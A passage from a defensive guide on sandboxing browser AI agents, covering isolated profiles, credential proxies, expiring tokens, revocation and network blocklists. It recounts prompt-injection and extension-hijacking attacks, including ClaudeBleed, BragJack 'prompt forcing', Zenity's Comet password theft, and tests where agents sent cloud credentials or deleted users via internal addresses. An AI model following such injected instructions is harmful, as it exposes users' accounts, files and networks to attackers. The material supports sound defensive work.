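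The private window also uses the same profile as regular windows. Chrome doesn't record new history there, but an extension with permission to read history can still read the old entries, and the browser may offer saved passwords on login pages. In Atlas, users could also confuse the private window, which logged them out of ChatGPT, with the agent's logged-out mode, which was a separate setting.

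If the agent is only available as an extension, it's safer to install it in a new profile with no logins or other extensions.

### Setting up a clean browser with Playwright MCP

Playwright is Microsoft's open-source tool for controlling browsers from software. Playwright MCP makes it available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools. By default, Playwright MCP keeps cookies and logins between sessions, with one profile for each project folder, according to Playwright's *Profile & State*. Tasks that start in the same folder therefore share logins.

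The `--isolated` option changes this by keeping the profile in memory and discarding it at the end of the session. A setup for public research could look like this:

1. Create a separate user account for the agent in the computer's operating system. It should have an empty working folder and no permission to read anyone's personal files.
2. Under that account, add Playwright MCP to the configuration of the AI application, using the settings below.
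3. Start a new session for each task and close the browser afterwards. Two tasks in one session would share cookies.
4. Look at the browser before the first real task. Playwright MCP shows its window by default, so it is easy to check for extensions and saved passwords. On a work computer, company policy may install extensions in every profile.
5. Have the agent download a harmless file to see where it lands. The folder should be one that only this agent uses, and the user should empty it between tasks.

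```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "playwright": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "@playwright/mcp@latest",
        "--isolated",
        "--output-dir=/home/agent/output"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Files that Playwright names itself go in the output folder. The `latest` tag runs the newest version each time. Replacing it with a version number prevents an update from changing the setup unnoticed.

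Several other options, most of them described in Playwright's *Configuration*, would undo part of the isolation. Anyone reviewing an existing setup should look for them:

| Option | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `--extension` | Connects the agent to tabs in an existing browser |
| `--cdp-endpoint` | Connects it to a browser that is already running |
| `--storage-state` | Loads saved cookies, and any logins they carry, at the start |
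| `--caps=storage` | Gives the agent tools to save and restore logins |
| `--shared-browser-context` | Lets several connected applications use the same cookies |
| `--allow-unrestricted-file-access` | Lets it open local files outside the project folder |

A task that must keep a login between runs can use its own data directory. `--user-data-dir=/home/agent/profiles/supplier-portal` then replaces `--isolated`, since Playwright doesn't accept both. The directory should start empty, be used for only one account, and be deleted when the task is finished.

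The mode is worth writing out even where it is the default, because defaults differ between tools. According to Playwright's *Sessions & Dashboard*, Playwright's command-line version keeps the profile in memory unless the user asks for a persistent one, the opposite of Playwright MCP's default.

Playwright MCP normally refuses to open files outside the project folder, but Playwright describes this restriction as a convenience, not a security boundary. It advises relying on permissions in the client, the AI application that calls Playwright. The client may be the larger risk, because a coding agent that can run commands can read files without a browser. This is why the first step above gives the agent its own operating system account.

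### Chrome's restriction on the everyday profile

Some older instructions for browser agents call for starting the user's everyday Chrome with remote debugging turned on, which lets another program control the browser and read its data. Harris (2025) explains in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* that attackers had increasingly used remote debugging to extract cookies after Chrome introduced App-Bound Encryption, which protects stored cookies and credentials.

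Since version 136, Chrome ignores the `--remote-debugging-port` and `--remote-debugging-pipe` switches for its default data directory. To use them, a program has to add `--user-data-dir` and name a different directory, whose data Chrome encrypts with a different key. Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser intended for automation, still accepts the switches for its default directory, so it is a poor place to keep personal logins.

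The restriction targeted malware, but it also blocked the simplest way for an agent to reach the user's everyday profile. Nine months later, Chrome for Developers' *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) announced an official way for coding agents to connect to a running browser, a feature that many users had requested. The user first has to enable remote debugging on a settings page. Chrome then asks for approval each time an agent tries to connect, and displays a banner while the connection lasts.

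In Chrome for Developers' *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*, Google warns that this approval gives the agent access to all data in the profile, including open tabs and cookies. Auto-connect works in Chrome 144 and later, and only if the agent's configuration contains `--autoConnect`. Without that option, Chrome's tool for agents starts a separate browser instance.

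The 2025 restriction still makes it harder for a program to attach to the everyday profile unnoticed, but it can't protect a user who clicks Allow.

### How products have handled logins

Several vendors have released agents in a browser without logins, and OpenAI has changed its designs quickly:

| Product | Earlier design | Later design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025: agent in the user's browser, with an optional logged-out mode | Retired, with 9 August 2026 as its last day |
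| Codex in-app browser | May 2026: no sign-in, cookies or extensions | July 2026: sign-in, password management and extensions, still separate from Chrome |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | July 2026: public pages only | Sign-in to supported sites, with logins that last |
| Brave AI browsing | Separate profile only, in a test version of the browser | May 2026: separate profile only, in all versions, as an experimental feature |

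Atlas was a browser for everyday use. On first launch, it offered to import the user's saved passwords, bookmarks and history, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). The agent worked in that same browser unless the user chose the logged-out mode, although OpenAI barred it from downloading files, installing extensions or using other programs. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists both downloads and account login among the capabilities promised as a replacement.

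OpenAI at first split Codex's browsing between two products. The in-app browser opened public pages and websites under development, and OpenAI's *In-app browser* referred users to the Chrome extension for anything that needed a login. The newsletter article *Open Sesame!* dates the extension's launch to 8 May 2026. By July the split had become less strict. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser that still doesn't use the Chrome profile but has its own logins, autofill and extensions. Even if this browser starts out empty, it can accumulate many saved logins within a month.

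The cloud browser changed in the same direction. In July it stopped whenever a site asked for a login. Now it pauses and shows the user a secure sign-in form that keeps the password from the model. OpenAI says the browser then stays signed in for future tasks until the session expires or the user deletes that site's cookies. It still cannot access the cookies, tabs or saved passwords on the user's own device.

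Claude Cowork, Anthropic's application for delegating office work, has a built-in browser that is separate from the user's own but offers to import cookies on first use. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that every site in the list is selected by default. Banking, email and sign-in services are labeled and listed first, so they are easy to deselect, but a user who confirms without changing the selection imports cookies for every site. Leaving those services unselected by default would be more consistent with Anthropic's strong advice against using the browser for financial accounts or other sensitive information. Company administrators can turn the import off.

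Brave has kept the strictest rule. Its agent works only in a separate profile, and the user has to start it deliberately. Brave's reasons are that hostile pages may take over the agent or the model may misunderstand the user, and that many people are logged in to their bank or email in the main profile. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Brave doesn't ask permission for each site, because frequent prompts with little context teach people to ignore warnings. It asks only when a second model flags an action as inconsistent with the user's request.

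These changes suggest that many people find an agent without logins too limited. Google said the same about Chrome's tool for coding agents. In *Add persistent browser state/cookie configuration to built-in Playwright MCP server*, a feature request for the code editor Cursor, a user complained that a fresh browser couldn't reach Google Docs, GitHub or internal company tools. One of the proposed settings would have the browser use the everyday Chrome profile.

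The evidence is still indirect, because none of these vendors has published how many tasks failed because the agent had no login. OpenAI repeatedly described the cloud browser's limits as applying "at launch", so the missing sign-in may have been an unfinished feature more than a safety decision. Brave's choice is also weak evidence about demand, because its agent is still an experiment that users have to switch on.

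OpenAI kept the new logins in separate browsers. This suggests a compromise for tasks that need an account, in which the user signs in to one site inside the agent's browser and the agent can't reach anything in the user's everyday profile.

### Logins that return to the clean browser

Importing the user's cookies into a clean profile effectively signs the agent in, even on sites that require a second login step. A file of saved browser state carries the same risk. Playwright's example saves it as `auth-state.json` in the current folder, where an agent with file access could read it. Anyone who needs such a file should keep it outside the folders the agent can open.

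A browser profile can also accumulate logins without an import. Suppose the purchasing analyst from the earlier example signs in to the supplier portal on Monday so the agent can download invoices. On Thursday the agent uses the same profile to compare bearing prices at five distributors. The comparison needs no account, but if a distributor's page contains hostile instructions and the agent follows them, it can open the portal and read the firm's contract prices.

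The vendors' defaults make it likely that logins will build up in the agent's browser. Anthropic warns that once a user signs in to something in Cowork's browser, it stays available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. Brave's separate profile also persists after the window closes, and Brave says the user has to clear or delete it in the profile settings.

An attacker can also leave a login in the browser profile. In one of the Trail of Bits demonstrations, a hostile page signed the user in to the attacker's account. If the profile persists, that login could still be there a week later, when the user asks the agent to enter something private on the same site. A throwaway profile would have been deleted by then, along with the login.

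The simplest routine is to use a fresh profile for every public task. When a product can't provide one, the user can delete all stored cookies before each task. If that would sign the agent out of an account it needs later, the task that needs the account should run in a separate browser.

### Other extensions that take over the agent

An agent in the everyday profile shares the browser with every extension the user has installed. In April 2026, LayerX found that any extension, even one with no special permissions, could send commands to Claude's Chrome extension. Claude's extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, without checking whether Anthropic or another extension had put the script there. LayerX used the flaw, now called ClaudeBleed, to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send email as the user and copy code from a private GitHub repository.

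LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and had prepared a fix. The 6 May update added approval prompts, but LayerX bypassed them. On 15 July, Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) quoted another security company, Manifold Security, which said a bypass still worked eight releases later. Malwarebytes recommends turning off the setting that lets Claude act without asking. That is sensible but may not be enough, because LayerX had found a way to start an unrestricted session even when the user had chosen to approve actions.

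Other products had similar weaknesses. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported an attack that worked on the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, and on Claude's extension. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who discovered the attack, used an extension with ordinary permissions to insert code into the web pages that control each agent. In Chrome, this gave him local files and screenshots. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* reported that the hijacked agent in Comet read the last five emails in a test account and sent a summary of them to another address.

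Weizman calls the method prompt forcing. Unlike prompt injection, it delivers the instructions through the channel the agent trusts, so training a model to distrust web pages does little to stop it.

Google and Microsoft have fixed the flaws in Chrome 143.0.7499.192 and Edge 150.0.4078.48, according to Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026). The article also reports that Weizman received $20,500 in rewards for the five flaws and knew of no real attacks using them.

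Both ClaudeBleed and BragJack require the victim to already have a malicious extension, which is more common than it sounds. Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and reached more than 260,000 users. Google's extension store had featured several of them. Much of their behavior depended on remote servers, so their operators could change it after the store's review.

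A profile without other extensions removes this danger for the agent running there, but not for an agent left in the everyday profile. Someone who moves their research to a clean browser should also remove Claude's extension from the old one, or at least disable it when they aren't using it.

### Local files in a clean browser

A browser can also open files on the computer, through addresses that begin with `file://`. Shapira and colleagues exploited this in Browser Use, an agent framework that started a new local browser with none of the user's cookies. A comment on their travel site got the agent to open the computer's hosts file and submit its contents to the attacker's server. That file lists network names and rarely contains anything valuable, but the same method could have sent a tax return or a file of access keys.

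Blocking `file://` addresses stops the agent from opening local files directly in the browser. Playwright MCP blocks them by default, and Brave's agent can open only HTTPS pages, which should have the same effect. But a block in the browser doesn't cover the agent's other tools or the files it is supposed to use. If private invoices from Monday's task are still in the download folder on Thursday, a task that day could expose them.

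An operating-system account without access to personal files protects against more of these cases, because the system blocks access whichever program requests it. A virtual machine gives the same protection as long as the user doesn't share a personal folder with it. A remote browser cannot reach the user's disk, so it can leak only files that someone uploads to it or that it downloads.

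## Signing the agent in for one task without leaving it credentials

Five of the purchasing analyst's twenty tasks require logging in to one account, so someone has to sign the agent in. Vendors have concentrated on keeping the password away from the model, which is useful, but a hijacked agent can do plenty of damage in an account without seeing its password. The login may also keep working for weeks after the task is done.

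### Why a hidden password doesn't protect the account

Suppose the analyst signs the agent in to the supplier portal to download invoices. If the product hides the password from the model, the model can't repeat it in the chat or type it into a hostile page. Keeping the credential out of the agent's environment is safer still, because the machine where the agent runs then holds neither the password nor anything that works in its place, and an agent that searched the machine would find no credential to steal. With either protection, the agent can still use the account for as long as the portal accepts its requests.

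A website's session cookie lets the agent in without the password. The site then handles each click the same way, whether the analyst or a stranger's text prompted it.

Programs that use an access key have the same problem. In an example from Infisical, which makes software for managing developers' secrets, the agent's command contains only a placeholder for the key, but GitHub still accepts the request as the user's.

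Several of the attacks Zenity presented at Black Hat in August 2026 were of this kind. SC Media reported that Atlas made a user's private GitHub repositories public, that Gemini in Chrome deleted servers the user rented from Amazon, and that Claude's extension sent phishing emails without the user's knowledge. Hiding the passwords to those accounts would probably not have helped, because the attacks needed only a signed-in session.

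Hiding the password from the agent is still worthwhile, because a stolen password works from any computer until the user changes it, and also works on other sites where the user reused it. Many sites also require the password again before changing it or the recovery address, so a hijacked agent that doesn't have the password will find it harder to lock the user out.

There are several ways to let an agent in, and they can be combined:

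| Method | Who holds the secret | How long access lasts | What a hijacked agent can do meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-in form hidden from the model | The user has the password; the agent's browser has the session cookie | Until the site ends the session or the user clears the cookie | Almost anything the user can do on that site |
| Password manager fills the form | The password manager has the password; the agent's browser has the session cookie | The same | The same |
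| Credential proxy | Software outside the agent's environment | Until someone removes the key or stops the proxy | Anything the key permits on the approved host |
| Short-lived token | The agent, or a proxy acting for it | Until the token expires, unless something renews it | Only the actions the token covers |
| Separate account for the agent | Depends on how the agent signs in | Until someone closes the account or withdraws its permissions | Anything that account can see or do |

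### A sign-in form that the model can't see

OpenAI added sign-in to ChatGPT's cloud browser in August 2026. OpenAI describes the process as follows:

1. The agent reaches a supported sign-in page and pauses.
2. A second model checks the request, and the place where the password will go, for signs of phishing.
3. The user sees the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page before continuing.
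4. The user enters the username, password and any security code. These go straight to the remote browser, and ChatGPT doesn't store the username or password.
5. The site sends back a session cookie, and the agent continues with the task.

The second model can make mistakes, so the user should still read the address in step 3. If the user types a password into the chat instead, none of this protects it, because the model reads the whole conversation.

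MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* shows that a login kept for later tasks can carry over to other devices. The reviewer signed in to two websites on an iPhone and could then use both from a Mac without signing in again. This is convenient, but it also lets a task started on one device use a login that the user made on another and may have forgotten.

Signing in was the hardest part of the review. The feature didn't work at all in Safari on the Mac, some sites blocked the login, and sometimes the interface froze or the login panel didn't appear. One site on the iPhone required a CAPTCHA, which took several attempts. Once signed in, the agent collected and analyzed the data as asked. Someone who has struggled to log in will be reluctant to delete the cookie afterwards.

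### A password manager that fills the form

A password manager can sign the agent in without the user typing anything. 1Password has published an unusually full account of how its product does this with Claude:

1. The user connects the two desktop applications once. 1Password first checks Claude's code signature, which shows that the program really comes from Anthropic.
2. Each new agent session receives its own cryptographic keys. A login that the user approves for one session isn't available to any other.
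3. Claude asks for a login and may give a reason. 1Password shows the request to the user, who can approve it, choose a different login or refuse.
4. The approved login travels in encrypted form to 1Password's browser extension, which keeps it in memory and never writes it to disk.
5. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches the website saved with the login, then fills in the form and submits it.
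6. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.

Claude receives the login's title, username and associated websites, but not the password. The match in step 5 is a good defence against phishing because the extension compares addresses, regardless of how convincing a page looks. While Claude controls a tab, the extension also removes its usual suggestions and prompts from that tab so that Claude can't click on them.

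Step 3 is a weak point in the approval because a hijacked agent can give a plausible reason for wanting a login. 1Password uses the request only to find matching logins and treats everything in it as unverified, but a person still has to decide. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied. Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones got through. A prompt that appears only when the agent needs a login should get more attention than one that appears at every step.

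The extension discards 1Password's copy of the password when the agent reports that it has finished, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most. Discarding the password doesn't sign the agent out, because the website decides how long the session lasts, and the cookie may still work weeks later. 1Password lists as an accepted risk that what the agent does after signing in depends on the agent product's safeguards.

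According to 1Password, the feature at first required a Mac, both desktop applications and both browser extensions. The feature doesn't support passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key, and buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work. On 22 October, McNeal (2026) reported in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* that the company was extending the approach to Meta's Muse and to Grok, with more agents to follow. In the extended version, 1Password removes the credential once the website accepts the login, but the agent stays signed in so that it can do the task.

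### When the agent finds the password manager unlocked

The same password manager can be dangerous if the agent has access to it in the user's everyday browser. SC Media reported that when Zenity researchers used Comet to steal the passwords in a 1Password account, they also changed the master password and took the secret key that 1Password uses for account recovery. Those steps may lock the user out of the account.

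Hall and Sen (2026) explain in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* that the extension, when unlocked, can sign the browser in to the 1Password website automatically. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions could then open that website and view or edit saved items, or change account settings, as the user could. Hall and Sen had thanked Zenity for reporting this on 30 January, before the August talk. The extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, according to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*.

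Hall and Sen stress that attackers didn't break 1Password's encryption, and that the extension has no command to export everything and gives access to only one item at a time. These restrictions slow an agent that is stealing items through the extension, but they didn't protect the account in Zenity's demonstration and wouldn't stop an agent from opening items one by one on the website.

Zenity says Perplexity fixed the underlying problem in Comet before the researchers published, and that 1Password placed the cause in Perplexity's browser. Either company could have prevented the theft, because it required both an agent that followed strangers' instructions and a password store that opened without the user's confirmation. 1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website, but the user has to find it in the extension, under Settings and then Security. Someone who keeps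 an agent in the same browser should change that setting and shorten the time before the extension locks. Leaving the ordinary extension out of the agent's browser is safer still, because a locked extension becomes available to the agent again as soon as the user unlocks it for something else.

In Zenity's other login attack, Claude's extension waited for one-time codes to arrive by email, which worked because the agent could read the mailbox. A second login step only helps if it depends on something the agent can't reach, such as an authenticator app on the user's phone. The 1Password integration for Claude can also fill in one-time codes, so if the user keeps both the password and the code generator in 1Password, one mistaken approval can release the password and a code.

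### A proxy that adds the key

Research agents often read data from services through an API, using a key instead of a login page. The key is often stored in an environment variable that the agent can read.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic tested what can happen to such a key. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included reading a file of Amazon cloud credentials and sending its contents to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Defences against hostile web pages had nothing to detect because the instructions came from the user, so the file should have been kept where Claude could not read it.

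A credential proxy solves this by keeping the real key outside the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent runs. Docker's *Manage credentials* and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describe two versions. They differ in detail but work in roughly the same way:

1. A person stores the real key outside the sandbox. Docker uses the computer's own password store where there is one, and Anthropic keeps the key in a vault on its servers.
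2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, a string that is useless anywhere else.
3. The agent sends a request containing the placeholder.
4. The proxy intercepts the request and checks whether its destination is on the list of approved hosts.
5. If it is, the proxy puts in the real key and forwards the request. A request to any other host leaves with the placeholder or without a key.

To change a request, the proxy must first decrypt it, so the sandbox has to trust a certificate that the proxy controls. Lens is a tool for managing servers, and its *Credential Bindings* describes a safe way to do this. Each sandbox gets its own certificate authority, which Lens destroys when the sandbox exits.

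The proxy prevents theft of the key, but the agent can still use it. If the key allows the agent to delete files on the approved host, an injected instruction could make it do so. Approval meant for one host may also cover several. Docker's built-in GitHub setting adds the key to requests for six domains, including the one for gists, the public snippets that Trail of Bits used in its attack. An agent with a sufficiently broad GitHub key could publish private text there without contacting an unapproved site.

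Anthropic's proxy can replace the placeholder with the real key in a request's headers, which carry technical information, or in its body, which carries the content. By default it does both, so if a hijacked agent included the placeholder in a public comment on an approved site, the proxy would put the real key into the comment. Replacing the placeholder only in the headers, which Anthropic calls the narrower configuration, avoids this, and most services accept keys there.

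The protection also fails if the service returns a new credential. Anthropic's proxy changes only outgoing requests, so if the agent exchanges its key for a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Docker's `passthrough` option also sends real tokens into the sandbox. A proxy that changes only outgoing requests can't by itself keep a website's session cookie away from a browser agent either.

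Some programs won't work with a placeholder key. They may reject it at startup because it has the wrong format, or use it to calculate a signature, which will be invalid because the key is fake.

A proxy should also refuse keys that belong to someone else. An outside researcher reported a flaw to Anthropic that let an attacker steal a user's files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service, and Claude used that key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic. Anthropic fixed this by having a proxy reject any request to its service that doesn't carry the session's own token.

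Anyone using Docker's version should check how widely a key applies, because stored keys are available to all sandboxes by default. This command limits the key to one sandbox, here called `invoice-run`:

```console
sbx secret set github --sandbox invoice-run
```

### Tokens that expire

A short-lived token contains or refers to a list of permitted actions and an expiry time. The service checks both at every request. If the token allows reading one folder until 10:15, the service won't let the agent delete a file at 10:05 or read one at 10:20. Someone other than the agent has to request the token, because an agent that can issue its own tokens can give itself more access.

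If the agent holds the token directly, a hostile page may get the agent to send it to an attacker, who can use it until it expires. A proxy can hold the token instead, so that the token is both short-lived and out of the agent's reach. Claude Cowork keeps the user's main credentials in the computer's password store and gives the agent's virtual machine a restricted token for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without signing the user out.

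A short token lifetime doesn't limit how long an agent has access if something keeps renewing the token. When an agent connects to a server cluster, Lens uses tokens that last 60 seconds, and its proxy requests a new one before the old one expires. A thief could use a stolen token for at most a minute, but a hijacked agent keeps its access for as long as the proxy keeps renewing. A refresh token, which an application exchanges for new access tokens, creates the same problem. It is a standing credential, meaning one that stays available between tasks, even if each access token lasts only an hour. A task that should end after 15 minutes needs a token that nothing will renew.

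Many services can't restrict a token to one folder or let the user choose when it expires. The next best choice is usually a separate account with access to only that folder.

### An invoice folder compared with a mailbox

Suppose the analyst wants the agent to add up last month's invoices, which are in a folder in the firm's document store and in the analyst's mailbox, where the suppliers sent them. The agent can use a read-only token for the folder that expires after 15 minutes, or sign in to the mailbox, where a session lasts 30 days. In this example, with invented numbers, the folder holds 40 invoices, the mailbox holds 18,000 messages and receives 60 more a day, and the analyst usually runs 20 agent tasks a week, all in the same browser.

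| | Token for the invoice folder | Mailbox session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents at the start | 40 | 18,000 |
| Documents that arrive while access lasts | 0 | 1,800 |
| Total documents exposed | 40 | 19,800 |
| Hours of access | 0.25 | 720 |
| Agent tasks run during that time | 1 | About 86 |
| Can the agent send or delete anything? | No | Yes |

The mailbox session exposes 495 times as many documents for 2,880 times as long. These ratios shouldn't be multiplied into a single risk score, because limiting documents and limiting time protect against different risks.

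The 15-minute limit does little to protect the invoices, because an agent that copies one document a second can take them all in 40 seconds. The firm's other documents are safe because the token covers only one folder. If the analyst had limited the mailbox session to 15 minutes instead, the agent could have copied 900 messages at the same speed and searched for the most valuable ones first.

The time limit matters more for later tasks. The agent runs about 86 tasks during the mailbox session. Most have nothing to do with email, but many open pages written by strangers, and any of those pages could contain instructions to search the mailbox. With the token, only the invoice task carries that risk.

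Making the token read-only prevents the agent from deleting or changing invoices. Read-only access would help less with the mailbox, since the agent could still read password resets and login codes.

### An account that belongs to the agent

The analyst could also ask the supplier to create a second portal user for the agent, with permission to download invoices but not to see contract prices or place orders. If a page hijacks the agent, the attacker gets the invoices and whatever else that user can see. The portal's log also shows which actions were the agent's, which is hard to work out when the agent and the analyst share a login.

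Signing the agent in to an account with limited permissions is the most reliable way to narrow its access on a website that has no suitable tokens, because the website blocks everything outside those permissions. This works even if the agent's software has a flaw or the user approves something by mistake. Anthropic similarly says that an agent that can only read a database can be useful in far more places than one that can write to live systems.

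The agent's account must start with no permissions and receive only those the task needs. Copying the analyst's permissions to a new username would make the agent's actions easier to identify in the log but do little to limit its access. Password resets should go to an email address whose inbox the agent can't read. Someone should also review the permissions from time to time, since people tend to add access when a task fails and forget to remove it.

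A separate account for the agent can require an extra licence, and some services don't offer a second user with fewer rights. Banks and shops, for example, often have only one kind of personal login. The account also remains after the task ends, so the agent still needs a limited way to sign in, such as a fresh browser that is deleted afterwards.

### Why people keep logins anyway

Signing in again for each task takes time, so some vendors let agents reuse a saved login. In February 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) added saved profiles to AgentCore Browser, its remote browser for agents. A developer signs in once and saves the profile, and later sessions start already signed in. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) says this cuts the time to set up a session "from minutes to tens of seconds" for customers who run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day.

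AWS doesn't give exact times or say how it measured them. If setup time fell from two minutes to 30 seconds, a company with 1,000 sessions a day would save 25 hours of waiting daily. That is a strong reason to keep logins, and it explains why people often ignore advice to sign in again each time. The analyst would save only 7.5 minutes a week across five single-account tasks.

The drawback of a saved profile is that it works like a key to the account. AWS's *create_browser_profile* lists cookies, two kinds of site data and browsing history among a profile's contents. Several sessions can use the same profile at once, so one login may be open in many browsers. AWS also offers a read-only mode, which appears to stop a session from changing the saved profile. The agent could still make changes on the website, such as placing an order.

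AWS's *Using browser profiles* warns that profiles may contain login cookies and tells customers to restrict who can use the profiles. Websites set the cookies' expiry dates, so AWS can't say how long a saved login will last. A company that needs saved profiles can limit the damage by giving each profile a single agent account and never loading these profiles for tasks on the open web.

Most leftover logins remain because nobody cleared them. When the task is finished, nothing on the screen shows the user that the session is still open. The software that starts the agent should clear the login rather than rely on the agent to sign out, because the task may crash first or a hijacked agent may not comply. Infisical's proxy, for example, revokes the temporary credentials it has issued and discards its copies of the others when the agent's program exits.

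### Revoking access

Deleting a login from the agent's browser doesn't cancel it at the website. If an attacker has another copy of the cookie, that copy may work until the website ends the session. Removing a key from a proxy likewise leaves the key valid at the service that issued it. The steps below cover both deletion and cancellation, in order. The first four are suitable after any task that used an account, and the fifth is for cases where the agent may have been hijacked.

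1. **Stop the agent and close its browser.** This comes first because running sessions can keep access that the user has already deleted elsewhere. In AWS's browser, for example, active sessions continue with the profile data they started with.

2. **End the session at the website.** From a browser that the agent doesn't control, open the account's security settings, find the list of devices or sessions, and sign out the agent's. If the list is unclear, sign out everywhere.

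3. **Cancel tokens and keys where they came from.** Revoke them in the service's own settings, then remove the stored copies. With Docker, `sbx secret ls` lists stored keys and `sbx secret rm github` removes the one for GitHub. Delete any sandbox that was using it, since changes to a shared key don't reach existing sandboxes. In Anthropic's vaults, archiving a credential erases the secret but keeps a record for auditors. Running sessions lose access at their next periodic check, which may not be immediate. Some services accept a short-lived token until it expires even after the user revokes it, another reason to keep lifetimes short.

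4. **Delete the saved login.** In ChatGPT, open Settings, then Cloud browser, then Cookies under Browser data, and clear the site. In AWS, delete the saved profile. On a local machine, delete the throwaway profile and any file of saved browser state. If the agent no longer needs 1Password, disconnect it in Claude's desktop application under Customize and then Connectors.

5. **After a suspected hijacking, change the password and look for what the attacker left behind.** Use a device that the agent never controlled. Check the recovery address and phone number, mail forwarding rules, connected applications and any tokens created since the task began, because each can let an attacker back in after the password changes. If the agent could open the user's password manager, replace the passwords stored there as well, starting with the one for email.

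6. **Check that access has ended.** Start a new agent session and have it open a page that only a signed-in user can see. It should get the login page. For a key or token, repeat a harmless request that worked before, using the old credential, and make sure that the service refuses it.

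## Blocking the agent from internal networks

Many machines on an office or home network serve pages to anyone who can connect, so an agent with no cookies, passwords or keys can still read those pages if the machine it runs on can reach them. Whoever sets up the agent must limit the addresses it can contact as well as the logins it holds.

### How a browser without cookies reaches private data

Internal services often require no password because their owners assumed that outsiders couldn't connect. A printer may list recently printed documents, a dashboard may show the week's sales, and a developer's database may accept connections from any program on the same laptop. A browser agent can give outsiders a way to reach these services, since it runs inside the network but may follow instructions from outside it.

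Some services log users in without a cookie. On a company's Windows computer, Chrome can sign in to intranet sites automatically with the user's Windows account, even in a clean profile. Running the agent under a separate local account with no rights on the company network prevents this.

On cloud machines, the provider's metadata service is a further weakness. It gives each virtual machine information about itself at a fixed address, usually 169.254.169.254. If the owner has allowed the machine to use a storage account, for example, the service also supplies temporary credentials for that account. Programs on the machine can normally request them without a password.

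In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested how easily a stranger can get an agent to open such services. They built a deliberately flawed concert-ticket website and gave its chatbot one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. An administration service on the same machine could list and delete users. It accepted connections only from that machine, so a stranger couldn't open it directly but could ask the chatbot to do so.

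In April 2026 the researchers tried four kinds of request on seven models, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 refused every time. The other five models deleted a user in all ten attempts. Deleting a user required only opening a certain address, so even an agent that can only fetch pages may be able to cause damage.

### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request to a place that the server can reach but the attacker can't. The same attack works on a browser agent running on a laptop, with the laptop in the server's place.

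*Silent Egress* (2026) compares the agent to a confused deputy, a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone with less. In classic SSRF, the attacker usually has to find an input that the server treats as an address and supply a correctly formatted address. With an agent, the attacker may only need to put a sentence in plain English on a web page.

The best-known case is the 2019 theft of data from the American bank Capital One. A former Amazon engineer found a misconfigured firewall server that the bank ran in Amazon's cloud, and used it to send requests to the metadata service. The service returned the server's credentials, which gave access to far more of the bank's storage than a firewall needed. She copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

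Later that year, AWS introduced a second version of its metadata service, which requires a program to get a token with a special type of request and then send that token in a header. This stops an agent that can only open web addresses, but not one that can run commands. Many machines also still accept the older version, so the service's address belongs on the blocked list for both kinds of agent.

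### Addresses to block

WICG, a group that develops new browser features, lists non-public addresses in its draft specification *Local Network Access*. The list is also a good starting point for an agent's blocklist. The table groups most of its entries. The number after the slash is how many leading bits are fixed, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address that begins with 10. The last column gives examples of typical uses, which don't come from the specification.

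| Addresses | Name | What is often there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 127.0.0.0/8 and ::1 | Loopback | The machine itself: test servers, databases, control ports of other programs |
| 0.0.0.0/8 and :: | Null and unspecified addresses | On some systems, another route to the machine itself |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | Private IPv4 | Routers, printers, file servers, company intranets |
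| 169.254.0.0/16 | Link-local IPv4 | Cloud metadata at 169.254.169.254 |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Carrier-grade NAT | Internet providers' internal networks, machines on a Tailscale private network, Alibaba Cloud's metadata service |
| 198.18.0.0/15 | Benchmarking | Network test equipment |
| fc00::/7 | Unique local IPv6 | Private IPv6 networks, and AWS metadata over IPv6 |
| fe80::/10 and fec0::/10 | Link-local and site-local IPv6 | Devices on the same network |
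| ::ffff:0:0/96 | IPv4-mapped IPv6 | Any IPv4 address in IPv6 notation, so the check must examine the IPv4 address inside |

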